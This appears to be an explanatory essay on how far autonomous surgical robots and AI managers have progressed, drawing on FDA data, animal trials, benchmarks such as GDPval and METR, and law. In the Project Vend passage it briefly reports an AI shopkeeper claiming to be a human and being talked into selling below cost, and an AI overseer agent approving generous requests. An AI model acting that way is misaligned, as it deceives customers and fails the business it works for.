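Researchers rate surgical robots by how much they do without a surgeon. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) used a five-level scale. They searched 37,981 records at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and found 49 surgical robots that it had cleared or re-cleared between 2015 and 2023.

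| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Follows the surgeon's movements | Controls it continuously | 42 |
| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out a preset action | Plans and starts the action | 4 |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Proposes a plan for the patient and carries it out | Approves the plan and watches | 3 |
| 4. High autonomy | Makes medical decisions during a procedure | Supervises | 0 |
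| 5. Full autonomy | Performs the whole operation | Nothing | 0 |

The best-known surgical robot, Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, is at level 1. A surgeon sits at a console and controls every movement of its instruments. Of the three robots at level 3, one mills bone for knee and hip replacements, one guides needles for prostate biopsies, and one harvests hair follicles. The FDA first cleared two of them in 2011 and the third in 2015, so no new robot reached level 3 in the next eight years.

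Researchers apply the autonomy scale inconsistently. *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022) puts the da Vinci robot at level 0. *Surgery 4.0*, a review from August 2026, puts bone milling and laser eye surgery at level 4 because the machine does the cutting after the surgeon sets the plan. An announcement of "level 4 surgery" could therefore describe a machine that hospitals have used for years.

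Surgeons still control operations in hospitals, according to *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026). Even a level 5 robot for one operation would automate a task rather than the surgeon's whole job, because a surgeon also decides whether to operate and looks after the patient if something goes wrong days later.

### Sewing a pig's bowel

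Saeidi and colleagues built the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) to sew two cut ends of bowel together through small openings in the abdomen. One arm held a motorized sewing tool and the other a camera. When STAR operated on a pig, people first hung the bowel in place with threads and put fluorescent markers on its corners. The robot tracked the markers, waited for a pause in the pig's breathing and proposed where to put the stitches. An operator chose a plan, and the robot sewed one stitch at a time. After each stitch, it checked the tissue's position and requested a new plan if the tissue had moved more than 3 millimeters.

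On artificial bowel, STAR placed 83% of its stitches correctly on the first attempt and spaced them more evenly than surgeons who used hand-held tools or a da Vinci robot. In four live pigs, its first-attempt rate fell to 66%, and the operator adjusted the robot's position for the rest. A surgeon operating by hand on a fifth pig placed 57% correctly on the first attempt. The robot averaged 62 minutes, and the surgeon took 26. The robot had more human help in the live pigs than on the artificial bowel, since the operator had to fine-tune its starting position and approve each firing of the needle.

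All five pigs survived the planned week. The researchers then raised the pressure inside each join until it gave way or reached 1.2 pounds per square inch, the limit of the test. The surgeon's join and two of the robot's joins reached the limit, but the robot's other two gave way at 0.23 and 0.12. Saeidi and colleagues conclude that STAR could match expert surgeons at making leak-free joins, a generous reading of these results. The surgeon operated on only one pig, so nobody can tell whether the surgeon would have made some weak joins too.

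The pigs' bowels were also healthy. The robot did not have to find a diseased section, cut it out or stop any serious bleeding.

### Eight gallbladders

In 2025 a Johns Hopkins University group that included Axel Krieger, one of STAR's creators, tested a robot that needed no markers. The robot, described in Kim, Chen and Hansen's *SRT-H*, uses one neural network to choose the next step and express it in words, and another to turn the words into movements, much as Physical Intelligence's kitchen robots do. It learned from recordings of surgeons working on organs from dead pigs. It completed its task on all eight pig gallbladders it was tested on, outside the body and without human help.

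The robot also coped with some surprises. Fierce Biotech's *Johns Hopkins’ AI-powered, voice-controlled robot performs autonomous surgery* reports that it recovered after missing with an instrument. Newser's *Pig-Organ Trial Suggests AI Robot Surgeons Are Coming* reports that it succeeded when the researchers changed its starting position or changed the tissue's appearance with blood-like dye.

Eight successes out of eight are weak evidence of a low failure rate. A robot that failed 31% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of eight successes in a row:

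(1 − 0.31)⁸ ≈ 0.05

The task was also much smaller than suggested by headlines such as New Atlas' *Autonomous robot surgeon removes organs with 100% success rate*. The robot carried out 17 steps, such as gripping a duct, placing clips on it and cutting between them. *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset of the same kind of work, describes these steps as the clipping and cutting phase of a gallbladder removal. A surgeon must first expose the duct and artery, and afterward separate the gallbladder from the liver.

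Those other parts take most of the time. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) timed each part of two gallbladder removals in live pigs, in which a surgeon remotely controlled a humanoid robot. Clipping took about four of the 56 minutes in one operation and three of the 32 in the other. Separating the gallbladder from the liver took 32 and 23 minutes, respectively.

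A dead organ also doesn't bleed or move with the patient's breathing. *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy*, a 2021 review, compares the patient's anatomy to the road in autonomous driving and attributes most of the difficulty of automating surgery to how much that anatomy varies. In gallbladder surgery, the main bile duct sometimes runs close to the duct that the surgeon should cut, or inflammation makes the two hard to tell apart, and cutting the wrong one can injure the patient for life. This mistake happens in roughly 4 operations in 1,000, so a test on eight organs is far too small to show whether a robot would avoid it.

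### Live animals in 2026

Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, trained a two-armed robot to remove the appendix from live rabbits. The training data were 849 practice attempts on four rabbits, recorded by small sensors attached to a surgeon's ordinary instruments. The robot then operated once on each of four other rabbits and completed the operation in three. In the fourth, a safety system stopped one of the arms before the robot touched any tissue, and people finished by hand. All four of these rabbits survived the following week without visible problems.

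The robot was in control for only 15 to 34 seconds per rabbit. The surgeon positioned the instruments beforehand and pressed a key to indicate which of four phases the operation was in, such as lifting the appendix or cutting it. Yee and colleagues also built software to recognize the phase from video, but it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. The robot could therefore make the movements, but it relied on the surgeon to identify the phase.

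Liang and colleagues' pig operations bear directly on Musk's claim because they used a humanoid, the Unitree G1, which is a small and fairly cheap model. A surgeon made every decision, so the robot was at level 1, but the operations show how suitable a humanoid's body is for surgery. In a standard training exercise, moving pegs from one side of a board to the other, trained surgeons took 560 seconds on average with the humanoid, 118 with a da Vinci and 878 with hand-held instruments. When the humanoid traced an 8-centimeter circle, its instrument tip was typically about 10 millimeters off, compared with about 1 millimeter for surgical robots in hospitals.

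During the pig operations, the team had to recalibrate or reposition the humanoid eight times in the first case and four in the second. No clip applier fitted the robot, so people placed the clips with ordinary instruments. The second pig had a minor bile spill and some bleeding, which the surgeon controlled. A better humanoid would presumably have fewer of these problems, but a machine built for surgery doesn't have them.

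UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* describes the operations more favorably than the study does. In it, the surgeon Shanglei Liu, a co-author of the study, says a procedure with the humanoid is just as precise as one with a surgical robot, but the study's measurements contradict this. It also describes one of the operations as the work of two humanoids side by side. According to the study, the second humanoid helped only briefly, and a person did most of the assisting in both operations.

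Researchers have also begun to automate bleeding control. *Supervised Autonomous Bimanual Suction and Cauterization for Bleeding Control* (2026) describes a robot that finds an injury, sucks away the blood with one arm and seals the wound with heat from the other, while a person supervises. The robot was tested on low-grade injuries to a spleen outside the body with fluid pumped through it. Machines will probably perform chest surgery on their own later than abdominal surgery, according to *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, because the lungs keep moving and the largest blood vessels are close by.

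### Where machines already do more

Machines have more autonomy in procedures on tissue that stays still or that doctors can map beforehand. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and fixes the eye in place, and the laser cuts and reshapes the cornea by itself.

AquaBeam, a level 2 robot, removes prostate tissue with a jet of water after the surgeon marks the area on an ultrasound image. In a randomized trial with 181 men, the robot took about 4 minutes to remove the tissue, compared with 27 for surgeons using the standard method, and symptoms improved about equally in both groups. As with a bricklaying robot, the faster step saved little time overall. The whole operation took 33 minutes instead of 36, because people still had to prepare the patient, mark the area and stop the bleeding.

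The hair-transplant robot ARTAS photographs the scalp, follows each follicle as the patient moves, and cuts it out at a suitable angle. In a 2014 report on early patients, it cut through 6.6% of follicles on average, with a range of less than 1% to 32%. A mistake destroys a few hairs, which is probably one reason the FDA cleared such an autonomous machine so early.

Engineers at Rutgers University tested a blood-drawing robot on 31 people and reported in 2020 that it succeeded in 87% of them, and in 97% of the 25 whose veins were easy to find. The Dutch company Vitestro has since run much larger hospital trials of its own machine. These robots find a vein by ultrasound, and a failed attempt usually leads to a bruise and a second needle. Nurses most need help with difficult veins, but the Rutgers robot did worst on those.

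Teeth are well suited to robots because they are hard and a clamp can hold them still. In 2017 a robot in Xi'an, China, placed two dental implants in a woman's jaw while dentists watched. In 2024 Perceptive, a company in Boston, announced that its robot had prepared a patient's tooth for a crown in about 15 minutes, which normally takes a dentist much longer. These demonstrations on single patients don't show how often such robots fail.

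### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, made a forecast like Musk's about radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He said that people should stop training them, and that it was obvious AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten.

Ten years have now passed. In 2025 American hospitals offered 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology, a record at the time. The Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group, employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Yet by mid-2025 the FDA had authorized about 1,250 medical devices that use AI, roughly three-quarters of them for radiology.

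Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected AI to make radiologists more efficient and accurate.

The evidence partly supports him. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, breast screening with AI found 29% more cancers than the usual method and cut the number of radiologist readings by 44%. Two radiologists normally read each scan in Sweden. In the trial, the AI identified low-risk scans that needed only one, so every scan still had a human reader.

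Hinton's larger mistake was to treat one task as the whole job. A study of radiologists at three hospitals in Vancouver found that they spent only about 36% of their time interpreting images. The rest went on work such as advising other doctors, supervising scans, performing procedures and teaching. If software reduced the interpreting time to zero, a radiologist could do at most

1 / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 1.56

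times as much work. A hospital could respond by employing a third fewer radiologists, but doctors have been ordering more scans, and the extra capacity helps to meet that demand. This could change if demand stops growing or if AI takes over more of the other tasks. Hinton's forecast is good evidence against a ten-year deadline, but it doesn't show that radiologists' jobs are safe for another thirty years.

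### The sedation machine that hospitals didn't buy

Sedasys, made by a division of Johnson & Johnson, was meant to do part of an anesthesiologist's job. It gave patients the sedative propofol during colonoscopies and similar examinations. It tracked their breathing, heart rate and blood oxygen, and prompted them through an earpiece to squeeze a handset. If a patient was slow to respond or breathing poorly, the machine reduced or stopped the drug.

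In a trial with 1,000 patients, those sedated by Sedasys had smaller drops in blood oxygen than those sedated in the usual way by the examining doctor's team with other drugs. The company applied for approval in 2008, and an advisory panel backed the machine in 2009, but the FDA rejected it in 2010. The company appealed, and the FDA approved Sedasys in 2013. Hospitals could use it only for light to moderate sedation of fairly healthy adults, and only with an anesthesia professional immediately available.

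Sedasys cost about $150 per procedure, while an anesthesiologist could cost $600 to $2,000. But only a handful of US hospitals were using it by 2015, and Johnson & Johnson announced in March 2016 that it would stop selling the system because of poor sales.

Anesthesiologists' campaign against Sedasys, which people often describe as doctors protecting their income, probably mattered, but so did the conditions on its use. A clinic that still needed an anesthesia professional nearby saved much less than the price difference suggests. Many doctors and patients also preferred deeper sedation than Sedasys was allowed to give. In addition, an anesthesiologist could generally bill the insurer separately, while the clinic had to cover the machine's cost out of its own fee.

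Sedasys worked in its trial but failed as a product. Forecasts of robot surgeons based on a successful test should allow for the same outcome.

### Trials, approval, liability and payment

Most surgical robots reach the US market without a large trial. Lee and colleagues found that 44 of the 49 robots they studied came through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This usually takes the FDA about five months. The other five used the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of moderate-risk device and usually takes around a year. Only 19 of the 49 had published clinical test data with their clearance.

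The FDA could classify a robot that made its own medical decisions as high-risk, so the robot might need premarket approval, the strictest route. That review often takes a year or more, and the maker must usually complete a clinical trial first. Lee and colleagues also describe a possible shortcut. A company can add a little autonomy to each new version and compare it only with the one before, so after several quick clearances the robot could be very different from the original.

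A trial that could detect rare disasters would have to be very large. Suppose surgeons cut the wrong duct in p = 0.4% of gallbladder removals, and the FDA wants evidence that a robot's rate is no more than d = 0.4 percentage points higher, which would be double. A standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each group:

n ≈ 2 × (1.645 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d² ≈ 3,100

With the two numbers in the first bracket, the trial would have a 5% chance of passing a robot that is twice as dangerous as a surgeon and an 80% chance of passing one that is exactly as safe. It would need about 6,200 patients in total. But the FDA would probably accept a smaller trial that measured common complications, and then require the maker to track the rare ones after sales began.

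Liability is simple now because the surgeon approves whatever the robot does and takes responsibility for it. At level 4 or 5, the manufacturer or the hospital would have to accept much more of the responsibility, and insurers have no record of such robots' mistakes to use in setting premiums. Lee and colleagues add that a robot that makes its own decisions might count as practicing medicine, which the FDA doesn't regulate.

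Payment can take longer than approval. A 2023 study by Stanford researchers followed 64 new medical technologies that the FDA authorized between 2016 and 2019. Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, took a median of 5.7 years to cover them even partially.

This timeline optimistically assumes that by the end of 2028 a robot can reliably clip and cut in live pigs with a surgeon watching. The stage lengths below are rough, and some products will be faster.

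| Stage | Length | Complete by |
|---|---|---|
| First small study in people | 1–2 years | 2029–2030 |
| Main trial, including follow-up | 2–4 years | 2031–2034 |
| FDA review | 1–2 years | 2032–2036 |
| Medicare coverage | About 6 years | 2038–2042 |

The first three stages take four to eight years, but Musk's deadline of January 2029 is about two years away. The table also covers only one step of one operation.

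### Shortages, remote surgery and recorded operations

Shortages of surgeons could shorten some of these delays. The Association of American Medical Colleges projects that the United States will be short of 10,100 to 19,900 surgeons by 2036, and many poor countries have far fewer surgeons per person. Where patients would otherwise have no operation, regulators could reasonably accept a robot that is somewhat worse than a good surgeon. But a village without a surgeon usually also lacks an anesthetist, trained nurses and a reliable power supply, and the robot would need all of them.

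Shortages also don't necessarily favor robots that work alone. Krieger told Courthouse News that his group wants to help surgeons do more procedures with fewer complications, and is "not trying to replace surgeons". A level 3 robot that sewed up one patient while the surgeon started on the next could do a lot to relieve a shortage.

Remote surgery could both slow and speed up the move to autonomous surgery. A surgeon in a city who can operate on someone in a remote town reduces the need for an autonomous robot there. But the remote connection would let one surgeon supervise several partly autonomous robots, as Waymo's staff do with cars, and the robots' makers could use recordings of the operations for training.

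Recordings of robotic surgery are the strongest reason to expect faster progress than the history of surgical robots suggests. Surgeons performed about 3.15 million da Vinci procedures in 2025, according to the manufacturer's figures cited by Yee and colleagues. If each lasted an hour, recording them all would have produced about 3.15 million hours of data, while *ImitateCholec* contains about 20 hours, from 34 pig gallbladders. Researchers can already use some recordings of operations on people. *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) analyzed public data, including surgeons' hand movements, from human operations with Versius, another surgical robot.

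Most minimally invasive surgery still uses hand-held instruments, and Yee and colleagues built their sensors to capture those operations too. They also found that training first on dead rabbits made no difference in tests on recordings from live ones, which makes recordings from real operations especially valuable. Patients' privacy and companies' control of the data could prevent researchers from getting many of these recordings, and recordings of routine operations contain few emergencies. Even so, surgeons already produce far more recordings of skilled work than plumbers do.

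New Atlas reports that the Johns Hopkins team expects robots like theirs to operate on patients within the decade. This is plausible for a first trial of a single step, with a surgeon ready to take over. Routine use in ordinary hospitals is more likely in the late 2030s or the 2040s. Machines will probably draw blood and prepare teeth with little supervision before then, since mistakes in those procedures do less harm and trials are quick. A robot that performs a common operation from start to finish with no surgeon in the hospital is unlikely before 2045. Although it dates from 2016, the AI researchers' forecast of about 2053 for automating a surgeon's whole job is more credible than Musk's forecast of 2029.

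## How much of a manager's work can AI do, and when might it do the rest?

Automating plumbing and surgery depends partly on better robots, but managers mostly read, talk and decide. Software has taken over a good deal of their scheduling and paperwork, yet people still run almost every company, which suggests that clumsy robots are not the only obstacle to automation.

### Six parts of the job

Suppose one manager runs a plumbing company's branch of twelve plumbers. On Monday morning two of them call in sick, a supplier raises its prices, and a customer whose kitchen flooded last week asks for compensation.

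| Part of the job | At the plumbing branch | What AI does in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and analysis | Forecasting how many pipes will burst this winter | Drafts forecasts and reports, often as well as an expert |
| Monitoring and scheduling | Sending ten plumbers to 21 jobs | Does this routinely in many companies |
| Allocating resources | Choosing between a new van and a new apprentice | Reorders stock routinely, and has run a few small shops with odd mistakes |
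| Hiring and dismissing | Replacing a plumber who keeps missing appointments | Screens and interviews applicants, but a person usually decides |
| Negotiating | Resisting the supplier's price rise | Settles some small, standard contracts |
| Answering for results | Taking the blame for the flooded kitchen | Nothing, since courts hold people and companies responsible |

Managers do much of their work in conversation. Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria of Harvard Business School tracked 27 chief executives for three months each and found that they spent 61% of their working time face to face with other people. Tests of AI mostly cover planning and analysis, because reports are much easier to grade than negotiations.

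### Writing the report

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of AI on office work. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations, twelve of which involve managing or supervising others, such as financial managers, sales managers and supervisors of police officers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work, and a typical task takes an expert about seven hours. Other professionals compared an AI system's finished document with a human expert's, without knowing which was which.

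In 2025 the graders rated the best system's work as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, a 2026 model it has since replaced. Gizmodo lists sales managers among the occupations where the 2025 models did particularly well. OpenAI designed the test and sells systems that do well on it, though a rival's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, came first in 2025.

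The test covers only part of a manager's job. Each task comes with full instructions and the necessary files, and Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that involves talking to people, unwritten knowledge, or a company's own software. When they cut the instructions to 42% of their usual length in a side experiment, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what the task required. A branch manager often starts with much less information, perhaps only a feeling that the Tuesday jobs are running late.

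When GPT-5's work lost to the expert's, graders called it catastrophic about 3% of the time, meaning that it did something like insult a customer or recommend fraud. GPT-5 lost about 61% of the time, so roughly one in 55 of its documents was catastrophic. A manager who sent out one unchecked document every working day would send a catastrophic one about every eleven weeks. Newer models presumably do better, but someone still has to check their work.

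Patwardhan and colleagues estimated what this checking costs. If an expert reviews the AI's document and redoes the whole task whenever it isn't good enough, the average time is

time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the AI's working time, R is the review time, w is the share of documents that are good enough and H is the time the expert needs to do the task alone. On average, H was 404 minutes, R was 109 and M was about 4.5 for GPT-5. With GPT-5's success rate of 39%, the expert worked only 1.12 times as fast as without AI. At 85%, the expert would work 2.3 times as fast, if running and checking the newer model took as long. Even if every document were perfect, the speedup would be only 3.6 times, because reviewing each one would still take 109 minutes on average. A company can save much more time than that only if it stops checking the documents and accepts responsibility for them unread.

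### Finishing the project

AI does far worse at whole projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues collected 240 real freelance projects, such as architectural plans, videos and product designs, for *Remote Labor Index* (2025). The median project had taken a freelancer 11.5 hours. Evaluators compared the AI's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would have accepted the AI's version.

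The best AI agent completed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by July 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Fable 5 attempted only 218 of the projects before the US government restricted access to it, but it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed the rest. The top score rose more than sixfold in about eight months, so it will probably be well above 16% before long.

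GPT-5.5 completed 6.3% of these projects, although it had matched or beaten experts in 84.9% of comparisons on OpenAI's test. The freelance projects need more skill with design software than that test does, and one serious flaw can make a project useless to the client. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a building, but its 3D model was still flawed.

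The organizers also tried using AI to judge the results, and the AI judge's score for GPT-5.5 was almost three times too high. This matters because much of a manager's job is checking other people's work. A company that replaced both the designer and the design manager with today's AI would probably approve a lot of bad designs.

However, very few of the freelance projects resemble management. Managers do a great deal of work that involves dealing with people and work whose success takes time to judge. Mazeika and colleagues excluded both kinds, so the projects don't include improving a website's position in search results, for example.

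### A week of work that someone can check

The research group METR measures AI by its time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs each AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

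chance of success on a task of length t = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The number h is the length at which the system succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that h is 40 hours and β is 1. The system's horizon is then 10 hours at 80% success and 24 minutes at 99%. The 24-minute figure is an extrapolation, because METR would need many more tasks to measure horizons at 99% and doesn't report them. People usually quote the 50% horizon, but a manager who got half of the week's decisions wrong would soon lose the job.

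These horizons became hard to measure in 2026 because AI improved faster than METR could write longer tasks. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and in February METR (2026) described even its enlarged set as nearly saturated. If a system succeeds at almost every task, the results can't show the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. METR also corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March, and in May it warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. Tasks that take people weeks are expensive to write, and few real pieces of work that long are self-contained enough to serve as a test.

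Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which METR published on 20 November. Their new task set includes much longer tasks, with estimates of how long they would take people. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task AI can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach a working year, about 2,000 hours, around the middle of 2028. At the average pace since 2019, which METR (2026) put at one doubling every 196 days, it would reach a working year in late 2029.

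The same update also tested judgment, and AI did much worse. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A computer can't mark judgment the way it marks code, so AI's judgment may improve more slowly than its coding.

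Real office work is also messier than tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam looks at OpenAI's figures on the tasks its staff give to AI. At 80% success, the length of those tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. This is a useful correction, but it doesn't cleanly measure AI's ability, because staff choose which tasks to hand over and may be slow to try longer ones.

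METR itself lists reasons why an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do every job. Its figures are based on what a newcomer could do in that time, and an experienced employee who knows the company could do much more. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score.

### Running a shop for months

A few companies have put AI in charge of a real business, which tests many of these missing skills at once. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It chose the stock, set prices, ordered from wholesalers and exchanged messages with customers. The shop lost money. Staff persuaded the model to sell them tungsten cubes far below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

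Anthropic then gave the shop newer models and better tools, and it began to make a profit, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. The AI shopkeeper still made legal mistakes, and customers still manipulated it. Anthropic had added a second AI agent as chief executive to keep the shopkeeper in check, but this agent approved requests to treat customers generously about eight times as often as it refused them. When the Wall Street Journal tried a similar machine in its newsroom, journalists quickly talked it into giving things away.

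Andon Labs, which worked with Anthropic on these experiments, opened a shop in San Francisco in April 2026. An AI agent called Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human staff greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Luna soon ordered too many candles. Andon also put an AI agent in charge of a café in Stockholm. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, reports that in the first weeks the agent ordered 120 eggs though the café had no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

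A new human manager might overorder candles too, but would have noticed that the café had no stove. The experiments are weak evidence about how often such mistakes happen, because each involved one small business, with no similar human-run business for comparison. The move from a loss to a profit within a year is probably their most important result.

Running a business is also harder to learn than programming, because a manager often can't tell whether a decision worked. Suppose a shop's sales usually vary by about 20% from week to week, and a new layout raises them by 5%. For an 80% chance of noticing the improvement, the manager would need sales figures for this many weeks both before and after the change:

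weeks ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20/5)² ≈ 250

That is almost five years on each side, by which time the customers and the competition would have changed.

However, a chain that tried the new layout in 50 similar shops and kept the old one in 50 others could find out in about five weeks which works better. An AI system that managed all 100 shops could learn from every result at once, while a human manager mostly learns from one shop. Poor feedback is therefore a bigger obstacle to AI in a single café than in a large chain.

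### Software that already gives orders

Many people already take instructions from software. Ride-hailing apps assign drivers and set fares, and shops use programs to write staff rotas. In an OECD survey, 90% of American managers said their company had at least one tool for algorithmic management, compared with 79% in Europe and 40% in Japan, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026). A program that only records working hours could count, so the survey doesn't show that software runs 90% of American workplaces.

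Software makes some decisions better than managers do. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that tested applicants for low-skilled service jobs. The more often managers overruled the test's recommendations, the sooner their hires left.

More recent software also talks to the applicants. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) studied an experiment in which a voice program interviewed some of about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines, and recruiters interviewed the rest. The program's interviews led to 12% more job offers, and the people hired were 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. Recruiters still made every decision, using the recordings and test scores.

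Walmart has used a chatbot to negotiate with small suppliers that its buyers had no time for. In a Canadian pilot, the chatbot reached a deal with 64% of the suppliers and saved Walmart 1.5% on average. The contracts were standard, and the acceptable terms were set in advance. Persuading a key supplier to rescue a late project involves favors, threats and a long relationship, and there is little good evidence on how well AI would do this.

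Dismissal is the most contested use. Documents The Verge published in 2019 showed that Amazon's warehouse software could warn and dismiss workers for being slow without a supervisor's involvement, though Amazon said supervisors could override it. So software may already have handled part of nearly every kind of management decision somewhere, but usually for simple, closely measured jobs.

### Are companies cutting managers because of AI?

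Large companies have been removing layers of management, but AI is not clearly the cause. Amazon told its divisions in 2024 to raise the number of staff per manager by at least 15%, and by August 2025 Google had cut 35% of the managers who ran very small teams. When Amazon announced 14,000 office job cuts in October 2025, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, attributed them to the company's culture and said AI wasn't driving them yet.

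The consultancy Gartner predicted in 2024 that by the end of 2026, a fifth of organizations would use AI to flatten their structure, eliminating more than half of their middle-management jobs. Surveys make this look very unlikely. McKinsey found in 2025 that 23% of companies were expanding their use of AI agents somewhere in the business, but no more than 10% were doing so in any one department. Those shares have probably risen since. Upwork (2026) quotes the economist Nick Bloom on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives, who used AI for only about an hour and a half a week and mostly reported little measurable effect from it so far.

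AI could still cut the number of managers without doing anyone's whole job. If each manager supervises s people, a company with N workers needs N/s managers, then N/s² managers of managers, and so on. The total is about

managers ≈ N / (s − 1)

A company with 1,000 workers needs about 143 managers if each supervises eight people, and about 91 if each supervises twelve. If software saved managers enough time to supervise twelve people instead of eight, about a third of them would be surplus.

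Some evidence suggests that AI reduces the need for coordination. Manuel Hoffmann and colleagues followed about 187,000 open-source programmers, some of whom had free access to the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Those with access spent about 12% more of their activity on coding and 25% less on managing projects. But these were volunteers organizing their own work, so the result may not apply to companies with managers.

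Old forecasts that companies would become flatter were wrong about the number of managers but partly right about layers. In 1988 Drucker predicted that within twenty years a typical large business would have fewer than half as many levels of management and no more than a third as many managers. Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf studied more than 300 large American companies and found that the number of levels between the chief executive and the heads of divisions fell by about a quarter between 1986 and 1998. Companies removed some layers but also hired managers for new kinds of work, such as compliance and information technology, and they may do both again with AI.

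Better evidence on what causes the cuts should appear soon. From January 2027, a California law will require companies to report when AI or other automation has caused a mass layoff and to list the occupations affected, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). The state will publish summaries, but these may miss some cases because companies will decide how to describe their own layoffs.

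### Who may decide?

Company law in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a human being, and the United Kingdom requires at least one human director. In 2014 a Hong Kong investment firm said it had put an algorithm on its board, but legally the algorithm was only an observer. The law professor Shawn Bayern argues that someone could get around such rules by setting up a limited liability company, writing an agreement that hands control to software, and then withdrawing. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this.

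A company can't pass the blame to its software. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a grieving customer about a discount, and the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay. An AI agent has no savings or career to lose, so customers and shareholders will want a person or company they can sue.

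California has gone further on dismissals. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broad bill in 2025 because he thought it would burden companies that used even harmless tools, but he signed a narrower one, the "No Robo Bosses Act", in September 2026. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026), from July 2027 an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies on the system "primarily", a person must confirm the decision using the underlying data or other evidence, and the employer must tell the worker. For example, if a system flagged an employee as often absent and a reviewer found that the employee was on protected leave, the reviewer would have to discard the result.

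The act doesn't define "primarily", and it leaves out hiring, promotion and gig workers. Its effect will depend on how carefully reviewers check each decision. In 2023 an Amsterdam court ruled against Uber, which had closed drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, because the human review was little more than symbolic. If courts accept a quick click as a review, one person could approve hundreds of dismissals a day, whereas a real review would take up some of a person's time for each one.

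Workers object to some of these uses much more than to others. In a 2023 Pew survey, 71% of Americans opposed letting AI make the final decision on whom to hire, and only 7% favored it. But when applicants in the Philippine experiment could choose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI. People may be happy to be interviewed by AI as long as a person makes the hiring decision.

### A few years or much longer?

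Someone who expects AI to manage most workplaces by the early 2030s can make a good case. AI already writes many business documents about as well as experts do, and if METR's trend continues, it will be able to complete year-long software projects before 2030. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that AI is also speeding up AI research, which could bring that date forward. Hiring tests already work better than many managers' instincts. A new company could build itself around AI from the start, without reorganizing existing staff, and if it did well, its rivals would have to copy it. The law would require such a company to have only a few people at the top.

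Two arguments support a lasting human role in management. The first is that AI lacks judgment, is easy to manipulate and doesn't know how a particular workplace operates. This is true today but could change quickly, as the office shop's move from loss to profit suggests. The second is that people want a person to be in charge, to hear their complaints and take the blame. Better AI would not by itself change this preference, but the preference doesn't count against feasibility, which excludes any advantage that comes simply from being human. AI could therefore become able to do a manager's whole job while most companies still employ human managers.

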